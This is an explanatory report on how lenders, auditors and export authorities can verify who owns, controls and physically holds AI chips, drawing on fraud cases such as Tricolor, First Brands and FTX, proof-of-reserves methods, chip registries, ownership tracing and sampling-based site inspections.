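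Apparently nobody had the "borrowing bases" of all Tricolor's lenders. A borrowing base is the list of assets that determines how much a company may borrow. In American Banker's *Tricolor indictment alleges nearly $1B defrauded from banks*, the consultant Bruce Newmark says that auditors looked only at their own lender's list. He recommends adding up all the borrowing bases and comparing the total with the company's financial statements and bank accounts. This check is still needed when there is a custodian, as there was in Tricolor's bond deals (Wilmington Trust, according to Auto Finance News).

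The alleged fraud unravelled when a junior lender noticed in the data that the balances on some loans were not falling although Tricolor had marked them as up to date. In a recorded call that prosecutors quote, the founder, Daniel Chu, worried about an auditor who might tell the company to "pull this up on your screen". Tricolor could prepare a false list for its lenders, but falsifying every underlying record while an auditor watched would have been much harder. After Tricolor filed for bankruptcy, one of its lenders, Triumph, sent bankers and security teams to verify its collateral, inspect vehicles and take possession of them, according to American Banker's *Auto lender's bankruptcy sets off scramble after alleged fraud*.

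Chu denies the charges. Tricolor's former chief financial officer and a finance director pleaded guilty in December 2025, and its former chief operating officer pleaded guilty in June 2026 (National Law Review, *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder*, 2026). The SEC sued Chu and two of the others in August 2026, alleging that Tricolor told bond investors that their loans were free of other claims (SEC, *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold*, 2026). A judge has since excluded some of the evidence from searches of Chu's communications but allowed prosecutors to use the rest (Cameron, *Ex-Tricolor CEO Gets Partial Win Over Device Searches*, 2026). His trial is due to begin on 25 January 2027 (National Law Review, *Federal Investigators Face Scrutiny Over Electronic Evidence Search in Tricolor Criminal Case*).

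First Brands, a car-parts maker, pledged physical stock, so its case is closer to that of chips. The company had supposedly transferred inventory to separate companies that borrowed against it. Fortune (2025) reports that its interim chief executive, Charles Moore, said the same inventory apparently also remained in the borrowing base of First Brands' other loans. Moore put the debt from double-pledged inventory at $2.3 billion, according to Global Trade Review, and at least another $2.3 billion came from financing based largely on forged invoices.

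An investor who buys a company's invoices can check whether they are real by collecting payment directly from the company's customers. Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes "critical" to First Brands alleged fraud* describes a legal complaint alleging that First Brands instead collected the payments itself and passed the money on to Point Bonita, a fund that was one of its main financiers. This allegedly left the fund without regular contact with the customers who supposedly owed the money. Jefferies, one of the defendants, rejects the claims. A lender to a compute reseller would similarly lack contact with the reseller's customers if the reseller collected all the rent and forwarded a share.

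The paperwork could not have settled the matter either. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) points out that a clause calling a transaction a true sale does not prove that an invoice existed, that the seller owned it or that nobody else had already bought it.

Prosecutors indicted First Brands' founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward in January 2026, and both pleaded not guilty. A former executive, Peter Andrew Brumbergs, has admitted double-pledging collateral and is cooperating with prosecutors, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). The lenders are unlikely to recover much soon. Cohen and Clark's *First Brands* reports that the company had about $143 million left against nearly $6 billion of secured debt when the court refused to approve its liquidation plan.

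### Four ways to trace goods through a supply chain

A buyer does not always need to know which goods it has. Certification schemes for palm oil, timber and other commodities use several chain-of-custody models, which are sets of rules on how far suppliers may mix certified goods with other goods. The table lists the four main models and the kind of cloud contract each most resembles.

| Model | How suppliers handle the goods | What the buyer can say | Closest match in compute |
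|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | They keep goods from one source apart from all others | "These goods came from this source" | A dedicated server with a listed serial number |
| Segregated | They mix certified goods only with other certified goods | "All these goods came from certified sources" | Capacity from a pool in which every chip has passed the same check |
| Mass balance | They mix certified and uncertified goods, but sell no more as certified than they bought | "My supplier bought enough certified goods to cover my order" | Reserved capacity from a mixed pool |
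| Book and claim | They sell certificates separately from the goods | "I paid for this amount of certified production somewhere" | Credits that a customer can spend at any site |

Reserved capacity is usually closest to mass balance. The provider promises a customer, say, 500 chips from a larger pool, and an auditor can check that it hasn't promised more chips in total than the pool contains. But the classification depends on what the customer wants to prove. If all the chips in the pool are in Malaysia, but half belong to the provider and half to a leasing company, the contract is segregated for location and mass balance for ownership. The customer can truthfully say that its work runs in Malaysia but can't say who owns the chips it runs on.

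Mass balance may satisfy a customer who only wants to know that a provider has not oversold its capacity. A lender needs identity preserved, because it can only seize particular machines. An export authority also needs more than mass balance, because mass balance would let a provider offset 500 chips rented to a prohibited user against 500 compliant ones elsewhere.

### Material balance accounting

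The International Atomic Energy Agency applies a stricter kind of stock accounting, because it must consider that a state may be hiding nuclear material. For each part of a nuclear plant, the operator takes the opening stock, adds receipts and subtracts shipments. Inspectors compare the result with a physical count and investigate the difference, which they call "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal with powders and liquids, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to the equipment, so inspectors use statistics to judge whether it is too large. Chips can be counted exactly, so any difference needs explaining. A data centre that starts a quarter with 2,048 chips, receives 256 and ships 128 should have 2,176. If a count finds 2,168, eight chips are missing, which is one server's worth. The calculation cannot reveal chips that the operator never recorded receiving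 and keeps out of the count, so inspectors also need to match one site's shipments with the next site's receipts.

### Proof of reserves

Crypto-assets can't be physically inspected, but a public blockchain shows how many coins are at each address. It doesn't show who controls the address. An exchange that holds coins for its clients is a custodian, and it can publish a "proof of reserves" to show that it has enough coins to repay them. A complete proof covers both the coins the exchange holds and the coins it owes.

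To prove its holdings, the exchange first lists its addresses. Each address has a private key, a secret number that lets its holder spend the coins there. An examiner then gives the exchange a message it could not have predicted, such as the date followed by a random number. The exchange signs the message with each private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key without learning the private key. Finally, the examiner adds up the addresses' balances on the blockchain at an agreed moment.

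This proves that the exchange, or someone helping it, could use the keys. It does not prove that the exchange owns the coins, which it may have borrowed just for the proof or pledged to a lender. It also does not prove that nobody else has copies of the keys.

### Proof of liabilities

An exchange that holds $10 billion of coins is insolvent if it owes its clients $18 billion, so a proof of solvency has to cover what it owes as well as what it holds. The exchange can use a Merkle tree to prove what it owes without publishing every client's balance. The tree relies on a hash function, which converts any data into a short code. It is practically impossible to find two sets of data with the same code.

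Suppose an exchange has four clients, who together own 20 coins. H stands for the hash function, and each client has a secret ID.

| Entry | Coins | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | h1 = H(Ana's ID, 5) |
| Ben | 3 | h2 = H(Ben's ID, 3) |
| Chloe | 10 | h3 = H(Chloe's ID, 10) |
| Dev | 2 | h4 = H(Dev's ID, 2) |
| Ana and Ben | 8 | h5 = H(5, h1, 3, h2) |
| Chloe and Dev | 12 | h6 = H(10, h3, 2, h4) |
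| Root | 20 | h7 = H(8, h5, 12, h6) |

The exchange publishes only the root, which is the total of 20 coins and the code h7. To let Ben check that the total includes his balance, it sends him Ana's entry (5 coins and h1) and the combined entry for Chloe and Dev (12 coins and h6). Ben calculates h2 from his own ID and balance, combines it with Ana's entry to get h5, and combines that with Chloe and Dev's entry to get h7. If his result matches the published code, his three coins are part of the 20. He learns that another client has five coins, but not who it is. The method works well for large exchanges because even with a million clients, Ben would need only about 20 such entries.

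Now suppose that the exchange has only 18 coins. It could leave Dev out of the tree and publish a total of 18, which would match its reserves. Ana, Ben and Chloe would all find themselves in the tree, and only Dev could discover the omission. If an exchange omits k clients, and each client has an independent probability p of checking, the chance that at least one of them notices is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

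If 1 percent of clients check, an exchange that omits 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of being caught. If it omits ten clients with large balances, the chance is less than 10 percent. It could lower the chance further by omitting accounts that nobody has used for years.

The exchange could also keep all four clients in the tree and add an invented fifth with a balance of minus two coins. To rule this out, the exchanges Binance and OKX added zero-knowledge proofs in 2023. These let an exchange prove that the sums are correct and that its accounts meet rules against negative balances, without revealing the balances.

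### FTX and what exchanges have published since

FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have. John Ray, who took over the company, later told a court that its main exchange had 105 bitcoins left, while customers were entitled to nearly 100,000. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was sentenced in 2024 to 25 years in prison for fraud.

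Much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Former executives testified that FTX's software let Alameda's account, unlike other customers' accounts, fall far below zero. A list of liabilities that added up all the balances would have subtracted Alameda's debt from what FTX owed everyone else, hiding most of the shortage. An examiner would have had to treat the debt as a loan to a related company and ask whether Alameda could repay it.

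Within weeks, several exchanges published proofs of reserves, and Binance and OKX now publish them monthly. Some early versions listed only assets, not liabilities. In December 2022 the accounting firm Mazars reported on Binance's bitcoin holdings without giving an audit opinion, and it soon suspended such work for all its crypto clients. In March 2023 the PCAOB warned investors that these reports are not audits and may not reveal whether an exchange has borrowed the assets.

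The timing of the snapshot also matters. In October 2022, Crypto.com sent 320,000 ether, worth about $400 million, to another exchange, Gate.io, which published a proof of reserves that month. When users noticed the transfer in November, many suspected that the exchanges were lending each other coins for their snapshots. Crypto.com said it had sent the coins to the wrong address and had recovered them, and Gate.io said it had taken its snapshot before they arrived. These explanations may well be true, but a proof of reserves cannot rule out such a loan if the exchange chooses the date. An examiner could rule it out by checking all the exchanges at once, without warning.

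A compute provider could build the same kind of tree from its rental contracts, with chips in place of coins. In the Johor example, the reseller would publish the total number of chips it had rented out, and each tenant could check that the total included its 500. This would help to expose overselling, because a tenant that had paid for chips but was missing from the tree would complain. It would help BIS much less, because a company renting chips it may not lawfully use would be happy to be left out. The reseller could rent its other 536 chips to such a company and omit it from the tree, and no one would complain.

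## Establishing who owns and controls the chips

Having 256 servers in its racks does not prove that a data centre operator owns the chips inside. Similarly, a crypto exchange that signs a message with its private keys proves that it can move its coins but not that it owns them. Nobody issues certificates of title for servers, as US states do for cars, so an examiner has to piece ownership together from trade papers, then lenders' filings, then company registers, in that order because each source supplies the names to search for in the next.

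### From the serial number to the invoice

The examiner starts with the servers' serial numbers and the server maker's record of the chips inside them. In the Johor example, there are 256 serial numbers and 2,048 chip identifiers. The server maker knows who first bought each machine, and the examiner traces each later sale to the present owner through invoices, packing lists and proof of payment. Proof of payment matters because sales contracts often leave title with the seller until the buyer has paid in full. The server maker should send its records directly to the examiner, since a borrower could alter any records it passed along.

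Bloomberg traced a server like this in November 2026, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Bloomberg started with a serial number in a filing by a Chinese bank that had lent 96 million yuan against equipment in Shanghai. A public warranty database identified the maker, Taiwan's Gigabyte, and a model name matching the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips that require a US licence to ship to China. Bloomberg could trace the rack no further because Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. A lender, unlike a journalist, could have made that answer a condition of its loan. Another company at the site had disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which made them harder to trace.

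Customs declarations rarely include serial numbers, so the examiner compares dates, quantities, weights and prices. In May 2025 one of the Shanghai companies received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia that the customs document described as "storage chassis". But the product code was for computing servers, and the unit price of $264,108 was far too high for a chassis but normal for a server with H100 or H200 chips. Weight is also useful, since a GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

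This kind of matching is suggestive at best. C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found a Vietnamese company that seemed to be importing servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and that had sent similar hardware to Beijing. Without serial numbers, nobody can tell whether the hardware sent to Beijing was the same hardware that came from Taiwan.

The paperwork may also be consistent and still mislead. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not name Supermicro itself in the case. If the allegations are true, the serial numbers, invoices and delivery papers could all have matched, because the sham company was the buyer on record.

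### Searching for lenders and lessors

Next, the examiner looks for other claims on the chips. A US lender that takes business equipment as collateral normally files a financing statement, a short public notice under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The statement names the borrower and the lender and indicates the collateral, which it can do with just the words "all assets". If two lenders to the same company claim the same collateral, the first to file generally has priority.

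The states index these notices by the borrower's name, so an examiner can find out who has claims on a company's property, but usually not on a particular server. The Chinese bank's filing, which listed a serial number, was more informative than many American ones. A seller that supplied equipment on credit generally has 20 days after delivery to file and still rank ahead of earlier lenders, so a search on delivery day may miss the seller's claim.

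Leases are harder to find. Suppose a company sells its servers to a leasing firm and leases them back. The company keeps running the servers in the same racks, and its original purchase invoices are genuine, so a lender that relied on the invoices would accept another firm's property as collateral. Under US law, the leasing firm need not file a public notice if the lease is a true one, although many do as a precaution. The law treats some leases as disguised loans, for example when the customer cannot cancel and can buy the servers at the end for a nominal sum, and the leasing firm then needs to file like any other lender. An examiner who suspects a leaseback can check the company's bank statements for one large receipt followed by regular rent payments.

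If the leasing company in Johor is Malaysian, its lender has to register most kinds of security with the Companies Commission of Malaysia. A search there may also reveal influence that a list of shareholders would not show, because a lender that also wants to use the chips has leverage over the borrower. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, pledged its IT equipment to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had financed the group. The *New York Times* had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor on Alibaba's behalf.

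### What CoreWeave's lenders ask for

CoreWeave, a US cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, has borrowed heavily against them. Its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 was the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on it. The hardware and a customer contract secured the loan.

CoreWeave typically borrows through special-purpose companies, each set up to hold particular assets and the debt against them. It secured one 2025 loan on substantially all the assets of one such company. For another loan, it assigned part of its contract with OpenAI to the borrowing company, so that company held both the servers and the income from them.

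Two of the loan agreements are public, both of them CoreWeave's. *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) updates a loan from May 2024, and *Credit Agreement* (2026) covers a $3.1 billion loan. The table lists items that appear in one or both, and what each is usually for in secured lending.

| Item | Usual purpose | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | To show what the borrower is buying and from whom | Borrower and seller |
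| Serial numbers | To identify the pledged machines | Borrower |
| Perfection certificate | To give the exact company names and asset locations the lender needs for its filings | Borrower |
| Schedule of liens | To disclose existing claims | Borrower |
| Beneficial-ownership certification | To name the people behind the borrower | Borrower |
| Construction and installation report | To show that the servers have been installed | Borrower |
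| Collateral access agreement | To let the lender reach the servers, with the site owner's consent | Data centre operator or landlord |
| Technical advisor | To check engineering claims | Independent firm |

Most of this evidence comes from the borrower. The operator's agreement and the technical advisor's work are the most valuable because they come from other parties, although the borrower usually pays the advisor.

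Even well-advised lenders may take a while to sort out which company holds what. An amendment to the 2024 loan gave CoreWeave until 13 June 2025, more than a year after the original agreement, to deliver a perfection certificate. It also made temporary provision for subsidiaries in Spain, Britain and Sweden, and for the parent company in relation to certain other GPU servers in Sweden, "if any".

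A dishonest group with CoreWeave's structure could easily pledge the same servers twice, though there is no suggestion that CoreWeave has done so. Suppose such a group owns two special-purpose companies, A and B. A buys 256 servers and pledges them to one bank. The group then draws up an invoice for a sale from A to B, and B pledges the same servers to a second bank. Each bank searches under its own borrower's name and finds only its own filing. Each sends an inspector, who finds 256 servers with the right serial numbers.

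The second bank could protect itself by also searching under A's name, since the invoice identifies A as the seller. If the group instead forged an invoice from the server maker, the bank would have no reason to run that search and would have to check the invoice with the server maker directly. The bank could also ask the operator to confirm in writing that the operator had not acknowledged any other lender's claim to the servers with those serial numbers. If the sale to B never really took place, B had nothing to pledge, and the second bank has no claim on the servers, however early it filed.

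### From the owner to the ultimate parent

The customer named on the invoice is often a subsidiary. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the US rule of November 2026 requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Their aim is to identify the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group. A lender or sanctions authority may also want to identify the beneficial owner. Open Ownership, a transparency organisation, defines this as a person with an ultimate right to some of a company's income or assets, or the ability to control the company.

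The examiner traces ownership one company at a time, taking each shareholder's name from one register and looking it up in the next. Malaysian filings list Megaspeed as Speedmatrix's parent, and Megaspeed's own parent is another Singapore company, Swiftdata. In 2024, Megaspeed listed MSFusion as a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, but when The Business Times later checked, MSFusion's sole shareholder was a company in the Cayman Islands, where the public cannot inspect shareholder lists.

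Bloomberg met a similar obstacle in Japan. A commercial database listed NeXPower Japan as the ultimate owner of 83.3 percent of one of the Shanghai companies. The official Japanese register contained one company called NeXPower, founded in March 2025, but it does not list shareholders. Staff at NeXPower's registered address would not confirm that the company had its office there, and the director's address appeared to be a vacated home.

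Registers of beneficial owners should shorten this search, but many are closed or incomplete. The EU's highest court ended general public access to member states' registers in November 2022, and a journalist or lender now usually has to show a legitimate interest. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. Britain's register is open, but Indicator, a publication about online investigations, points out that it often omits the ultimate owner. The register also lists only people who hold more than 25 percent of a company or control it in some other way, so five partners with 20 percent each may not appear.

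A shell company is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because companies also use them to hide data centre projects from landowners, competitors and local opponents. In Ohio, city officials signed an agreement not to reveal who owned the developer of a $1 billion data centre. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced the developer to Meta through a single line in the developer's corporate filings. An examiner learns more from whether the company will identify its parent when a lender or regulator asks.

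### Ownership, control and the 50 percent rule

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive some, and often all, US-controlled goods. It traditionally treated an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company as a separate business. In September 2025 it adopted the Affiliates Rule, also called the 50 percent rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed parties.

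As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force. BIS suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS has not repealed the rule, so it will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again.

The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains how the rule measures ownership. Listed companies' stakes are added together, so two with 30 and 20 percent reach the threshold. The rule also applies through a chain of companies. If a listed company owned half of a holding company, and the holding company owned half of the leasing company in Johor, the rule would cover the leasing company even though the listed company's economic share was only 25 percent. A listed company's direct stake of 49 percent with the right to appoint the board would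 not trigger the rule, because the threshold is based only on ownership.

If an exporter knows that a listed company has a stake in its customer but not how large the stake is, the exporter must find out or apply for a licence, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) argues that this duty continues during the suspension.

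The rule would miss some of the best-known cases even if it were in force. Aivres, a Californian server maker, was called Inspur Systems until some time after the US added the Chinese company Inspur Group to the Entity List in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* puts Inspur's share of Aivres's parent at one third, well under the rule's ownership threshold. The rule also excludes US companies, whoever owns them.

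Trade records reported in IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced* suggest that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The records do not establish that anyone sent restricted chips on to China. A useful lesson for examiners is to search for a company's former names, which most registers keep.

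The November rule on remote access is broader because it counts a Chinese parent even if that parent is not on a list, but an exporter still has to identify the parent.

### What C4ADS found in 2026

C4ADS (2026) tried to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China using only public and commercial records. Its September report combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings.

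The procurement records showed that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), an earlier fact sheet, explains that buyers often placed the chips inside large orders from many vendors and used regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. One of its four examples is a tender that a university had not yet awarded, which shows only that the university wanted the chips.

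C4ADS identified 50 shipments in the trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Some records had no weight or freight cost, and some had suspiciously round values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

Megaspeed accounts for the largest figure, having imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS traced its ownership from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, to Swiftdata in 2023, but could not establish who owned Swiftdata. Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman, was briefly the main shareholder during the change, and a conference still listed her as Megaspeed's chairwoman in 2025. This is a good reason to suspect that the company's recorded owner no longer controlled it, though a conference programme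 is weak evidence of who runs a company.

C4ADS gives the $4.6 billion as the value of imports into Southeast Asia and says only that the owners "may have ties" to China. Tom's Hardware goes further and presents the figure as chips that went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with Swiftdata, several subsidiaries and the Alibaba company that had lent to Megaspeed. While the 50 percent rule is suspended, BIS has to name subsidiaries one by one, and the owners can form new ones.

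C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. At about $30,000 per chip, the average price in the procurement records, the 50 shipments would amount to some 440 chips. Adding the university purchases brings the total to about 500. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The two counts cover different periods and products, but the records that C4ADS searched still seem to include well under 1 percent of the trade. This makes them more useful for studying how diversion works than for estimating its scale.

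### A registry of chips

C4ADS had to reconstruct chip sales from fragmentary evidence because nobody had recorded them as they happened. A chip registry would record each sale at the time. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a system for verifying compliance with rules on AI training, and Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a registry with random inspections to catch smugglers.

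Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a hidden data centre need not be large. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. Inspectors would first locate the chips, either through declarations and site visits or by monitoring the factories, and then keep them under observation.

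The proposals leave much of the bookkeeping open. A workable registry would need at least these fields:

| Field | Who reports it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier and model | Chip maker | At manufacture |
| Server serial number | Server maker or repairer | On assembly, or when a chip moves to another server |
| Owner and ultimate parent | Seller and buyer, separately | On a sale, merger or change of parent |
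| Lender or lessor | Lender or lessor | When a loan or lease begins or ends |
| Location | Owner, with the operator's confirmation | Before and after a move |
| Status | Owner, with a repairer's or recycler's confirmation | On failure, loss, theft or destruction |

Two firms should report each important event so the registry can compare their accounts. If a seller reports a sale and no buyer confirms it within, say, ten days, the registry should flag the chip. The same applies when a chip leaves one site and does not arrive at another.

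The easiest way to hide a sale would be to report the chips as broken. If 2 percent of chips fail each year, the leasing company in Johor would write off about 41 of its 2,048 chips annually. It could sell that many working chips each year and report them as failed if the registry required no proof. The registry should therefore keep a failed chip on the owner's account until the maker or an approved recycler confirms receiving it. A replacement needs a new entry, linked to the old one. If the maker repairs the original and ships it to someone else, the old entry should reopen under the new owner. Chips reported lost or stolen should stay on the registry indefinitely, and inspectors should visit owners that often report losses.

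A registry like this would still be weaker than a securities depository, because a chip works whether or not it is registered, while a share is transferred by an entry in the depository's books. A government could narrow the difference by giving registry entries legal force. Under the Cape Town Convention, lenders and lessors register their interests in aircraft by the manufacturer's serial number, and an earlier registration generally beats a later one. A similar rule for chips would let the second bank in the example above search the registry for the servers themselves rather than for company A or B. The rule would protect lenders well, since they want enforceable claims, but it would give smugglers no reason to register.

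### Malaysia's planned disclosure duty

Malaysia may create a partial registry. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a planned law would require data centres to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. He also wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each site, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Of 117 approved data centre projects, 55 have begun operating. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes the law as still under consideration and refers to disclosures by applicants planning to build data centres, so it is unclear how the requirement would apply to existing ones.

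Johari later said that the duty would cover only GPUs under US export controls and that the ministry would use it to collect customer information continuously, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The article adds that the government expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Until then, operators have no such duty. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia has required permits for US-made AI chips leaving the country since July 2025, but requires no licence to import them and does not make data centres identify their end users.

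Johari has not said whether operators must report models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect the sites. These details will largely determine how useful the duty is. A count alone would not reveal that an operator had sent chips to China and bought replacements. Electricity use would not reveal the swap either, and it is a poor measure even of the number of chips.

### Cost, secrecy and sovereignty

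One objection to registries is cost. IAPS notes that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and it could hardly investigate millions of entries. But chip and server makers already assign serial numbers, so most of the work would be reporting transfers, and a $10 fee would add very little to the price of a $30,000 chip. IAPS suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the checking. Their help would be needed, because an unaudited registry would mostly contain what owners chose to report.

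Secrecy is a more serious problem. A full list of chips and locations would show competitors how much capacity a company has and give a hostile state a list of targets. Malaysian operators have also promised their clients confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, recommends a secure channel for operators to report to the authorities without exposing commercial information. The registry could also restrict searches, so that a lender with a serial number could check whether anyone else had a claim on that machine but could not browse other entries. A restricted registry would still be an attractive target for spies, which may be a reason to record each chip's country or region rather than its address.

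Governments may also refuse to let another state see into their industry. Malaysia's recent experience suggests that this objection is weaker in practice, at least among countries that want to keep buying US chips. On 1 December Johari told Parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Singapore has complained that the United States gave it limited information during its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. National registries that shared data about particular chips on request might suit both governments better than one database in Washington.

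China would presumably refuse to join a registry designed to enforce export controls against it, though it might accept one under a treaty that bound both sides. Without China's participation, the registry could not track a chip once it entered the country. It would still list the last owner on record, who would have to explain where the chip had gone.

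## Counting and inspecting chips on site

A registry entry for a server in Johor records where its owner says the server is. To confirm this, an inspector has to visit or make the operator show the server. An inspection can establish whether the chips exist and where they are on the day of the visit. Inspectors learn little from it about who owns or uses the chips, though they can ask for the job logs while on site.

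### Permission to enter and to log in

In the Johor example, the lender's contract is with the leasing company, but the operator controls access to the building and the tenants are running work on the machines. An inspector may therefore need consent from several firms, depending on how far the inspection goes.

| Step | Who has to agree | Where the right usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the hall and read labels | Operator, and its landlord if it has one | Collateral access agreement, export licence condition or treaty |
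| Open a server | Owner and operator | Lease or loan agreement |
| Log in and read the chips' own numbers | Whoever administers the machine | Service contract |
| Stop a server's work to test it | The customer using it | Audit clause in the rental contract |

The operator can't promise a lender that a server will be available for testing unless its contract with the reseller lets it interrupt the tenants' work. The reseller needs the same clause in its contracts with the tenants. A lender should insist on these clauses before it pays out the loan, when the borrower has the most reason to get them. Ordinary cloud customers rarely have a right to enter the data center. Large providers usually offer them an outside auditor's report on the provider's controls instead.

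A US export officer has no power to enter a building in Malaysia. BIS can make access a condition of an export licence and refuse later licences to a company that keeps officers out, but each visit depends on the company's consent and the Malaysian government's cooperation.

### Reading the serial numbers

Inspectors should work from the server maker's list of serial numbers. They should check that every listed server is on site and that every server on site is listed, as is done when counting a broker's securities. They need to include storerooms and the loading dock. At a minute per server, reading all 256 labels in Johor would take a little over four hours. A site with 100,000 chips, at eight chips per server, has 12,500 servers, and reading their labels would take one person 26 eight-hour days.

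Because a label is only a sticker, inspectors also need the serial numbers stored inside the machine. NVIDIA's management software can display each GPU's serial number on a running server. The management controller, a small separate computer on the main board, normally reports the server's own serial number. If the label and the server's internal number match the maker's record but two GPU numbers don't, somebody has replaced two GPUs, and the operator should have a repair record for them.

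A dishonest operator could alter its software to display false numbers. Inspectors can make this harder by starting the server from their own drive, or by opening the case and reading the numbers printed on the parts. Remote attestation, in which the chip signs its response with a key stored inside it, would be even harder to fake.

### Testing that the servers work

The simplest functional test is to give the server a calculation and time it. Multiplying two 16,384-by-16,384 tables of numbers takes about 8.8 trillion operations. An H100 SXM can perform at most 989.5 trillion such operations per second at 16 bits, so it needs at least 8.9 milliseconds and in practice somewhat longer. The A100, NVIDIA's previous generation, can perform at most 312 trillion per second, so it needs at least 28 milliseconds. A server with only older chips, or with no chips, would fail the test.

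The inspector should choose the numbers on the spot, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and unplug the network cables, so that no machine elsewhere can supply it. A laptop can check the result by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers, which takes far less arithmetic than the original calculation. The inspector can also measure the power draw, which is up to about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s under full load.

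The operator loses some rental income during testing. If each test takes an eight-chip server out of service for an hour, testing 52 servers uses 416 chip-hours, which would be worth about $1,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. It is usually harder to find a time when customers can stop their work.

### Seals

After testing a server, inspectors can put a numbered, tamper-evident seal across the lid and another between the server and its rack. At the next visit, intact seals are evidence that nobody has removed the chips or the server, so inspectors can concentrate on servers with broken seals.

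Repairs also break seals. In Johor, technicians might open about 40 servers a year to replace failed chips, and inspectors will need to match each broken seal with a repair record. Seals are also less secure than they look. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years testing commercial seals and defeated many of them quickly with simple tools. Inspectors can therefore test fewer servers at the second visit if the servers were sealed, but they still need to test some.

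### How many servers to test

Inspectors can read every label in Johor in a day, but they may not be able to test every server. They can test a random sample instead. If K of N servers are missing or fake, the probability that a random sample of n servers includes at least one of them is:

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. The fraction is the probability that the sample contains only genuine servers. This hypergeometric formula applies when inspectors do not pick the same server twice.

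Suppose 13 of the 256 servers, about 5 percent, are missing. The probability that a random sample of 52 includes at least one of them is P = 1 − C(243, 52) / C(256, 52) = 0.952. A sample of 51 gives 94.9 percent, just short of 95 percent. The table shows how the result depends on the number missing.

| Servers missing | Chance that a sample of 52 finds at least one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
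|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | 244 |
| 2 | 36.6% | 199 |
| 5 | 68.2% | 115 |
| 13 | 95.2% | 52 |
| 26 | 99.8% | 27 |

The size of the site matters much less. At a site ten times as large with the same proportion of servers missing (130 of 2,560), a sample of 57 would be enough. Sampling is therefore very efficient at large sites if the inspector only cares about losses of several percent.

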